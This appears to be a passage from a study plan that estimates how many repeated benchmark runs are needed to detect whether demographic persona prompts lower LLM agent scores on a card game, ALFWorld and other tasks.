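| The neutral prefix matches the baseline and the persona scores lower | Assigning the role lowers the score |

The published scores show roughly how many runs this would take. With a standard deviation of 8.2 points per score, detecting a loss of 12.2 points with 80% power takes eight repeats of the card-game test per condition. Three conditions, eight repeats and three models make 72 tests, the same number the original study needed for its 23 personas and the baseline. The card game drew attention because its measured effects were large, so the true loss is probably smaller than 12.2 points and would take more repeats to detect.

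Comparing identities with one another would take more repeats. To detect a 5-point difference between two personas, the tester would need more than 40 repeats of each. The tester could start with fewer games by playing a fresh set with only the most extreme cases, such as "from Africa" and "white" in DeepSeek-V3. If the original 32-point gap was mostly luck, it should shrink sharply.

In every condition, the tester should record how many games the agent lost because of illegal replies. If the prefix lowers the score only by causing these losses, a scaffold that repairs badly formatted moves might remove the problem.

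Detecting an effect of three tasks out of these 50 on ALFWorld would take about 11 sampled runs per condition. OS Interaction and Database have more tasks and steadier scores, so a few repeated baseline runs may be enough to tell whether a difference of a few tasks is unusual there.
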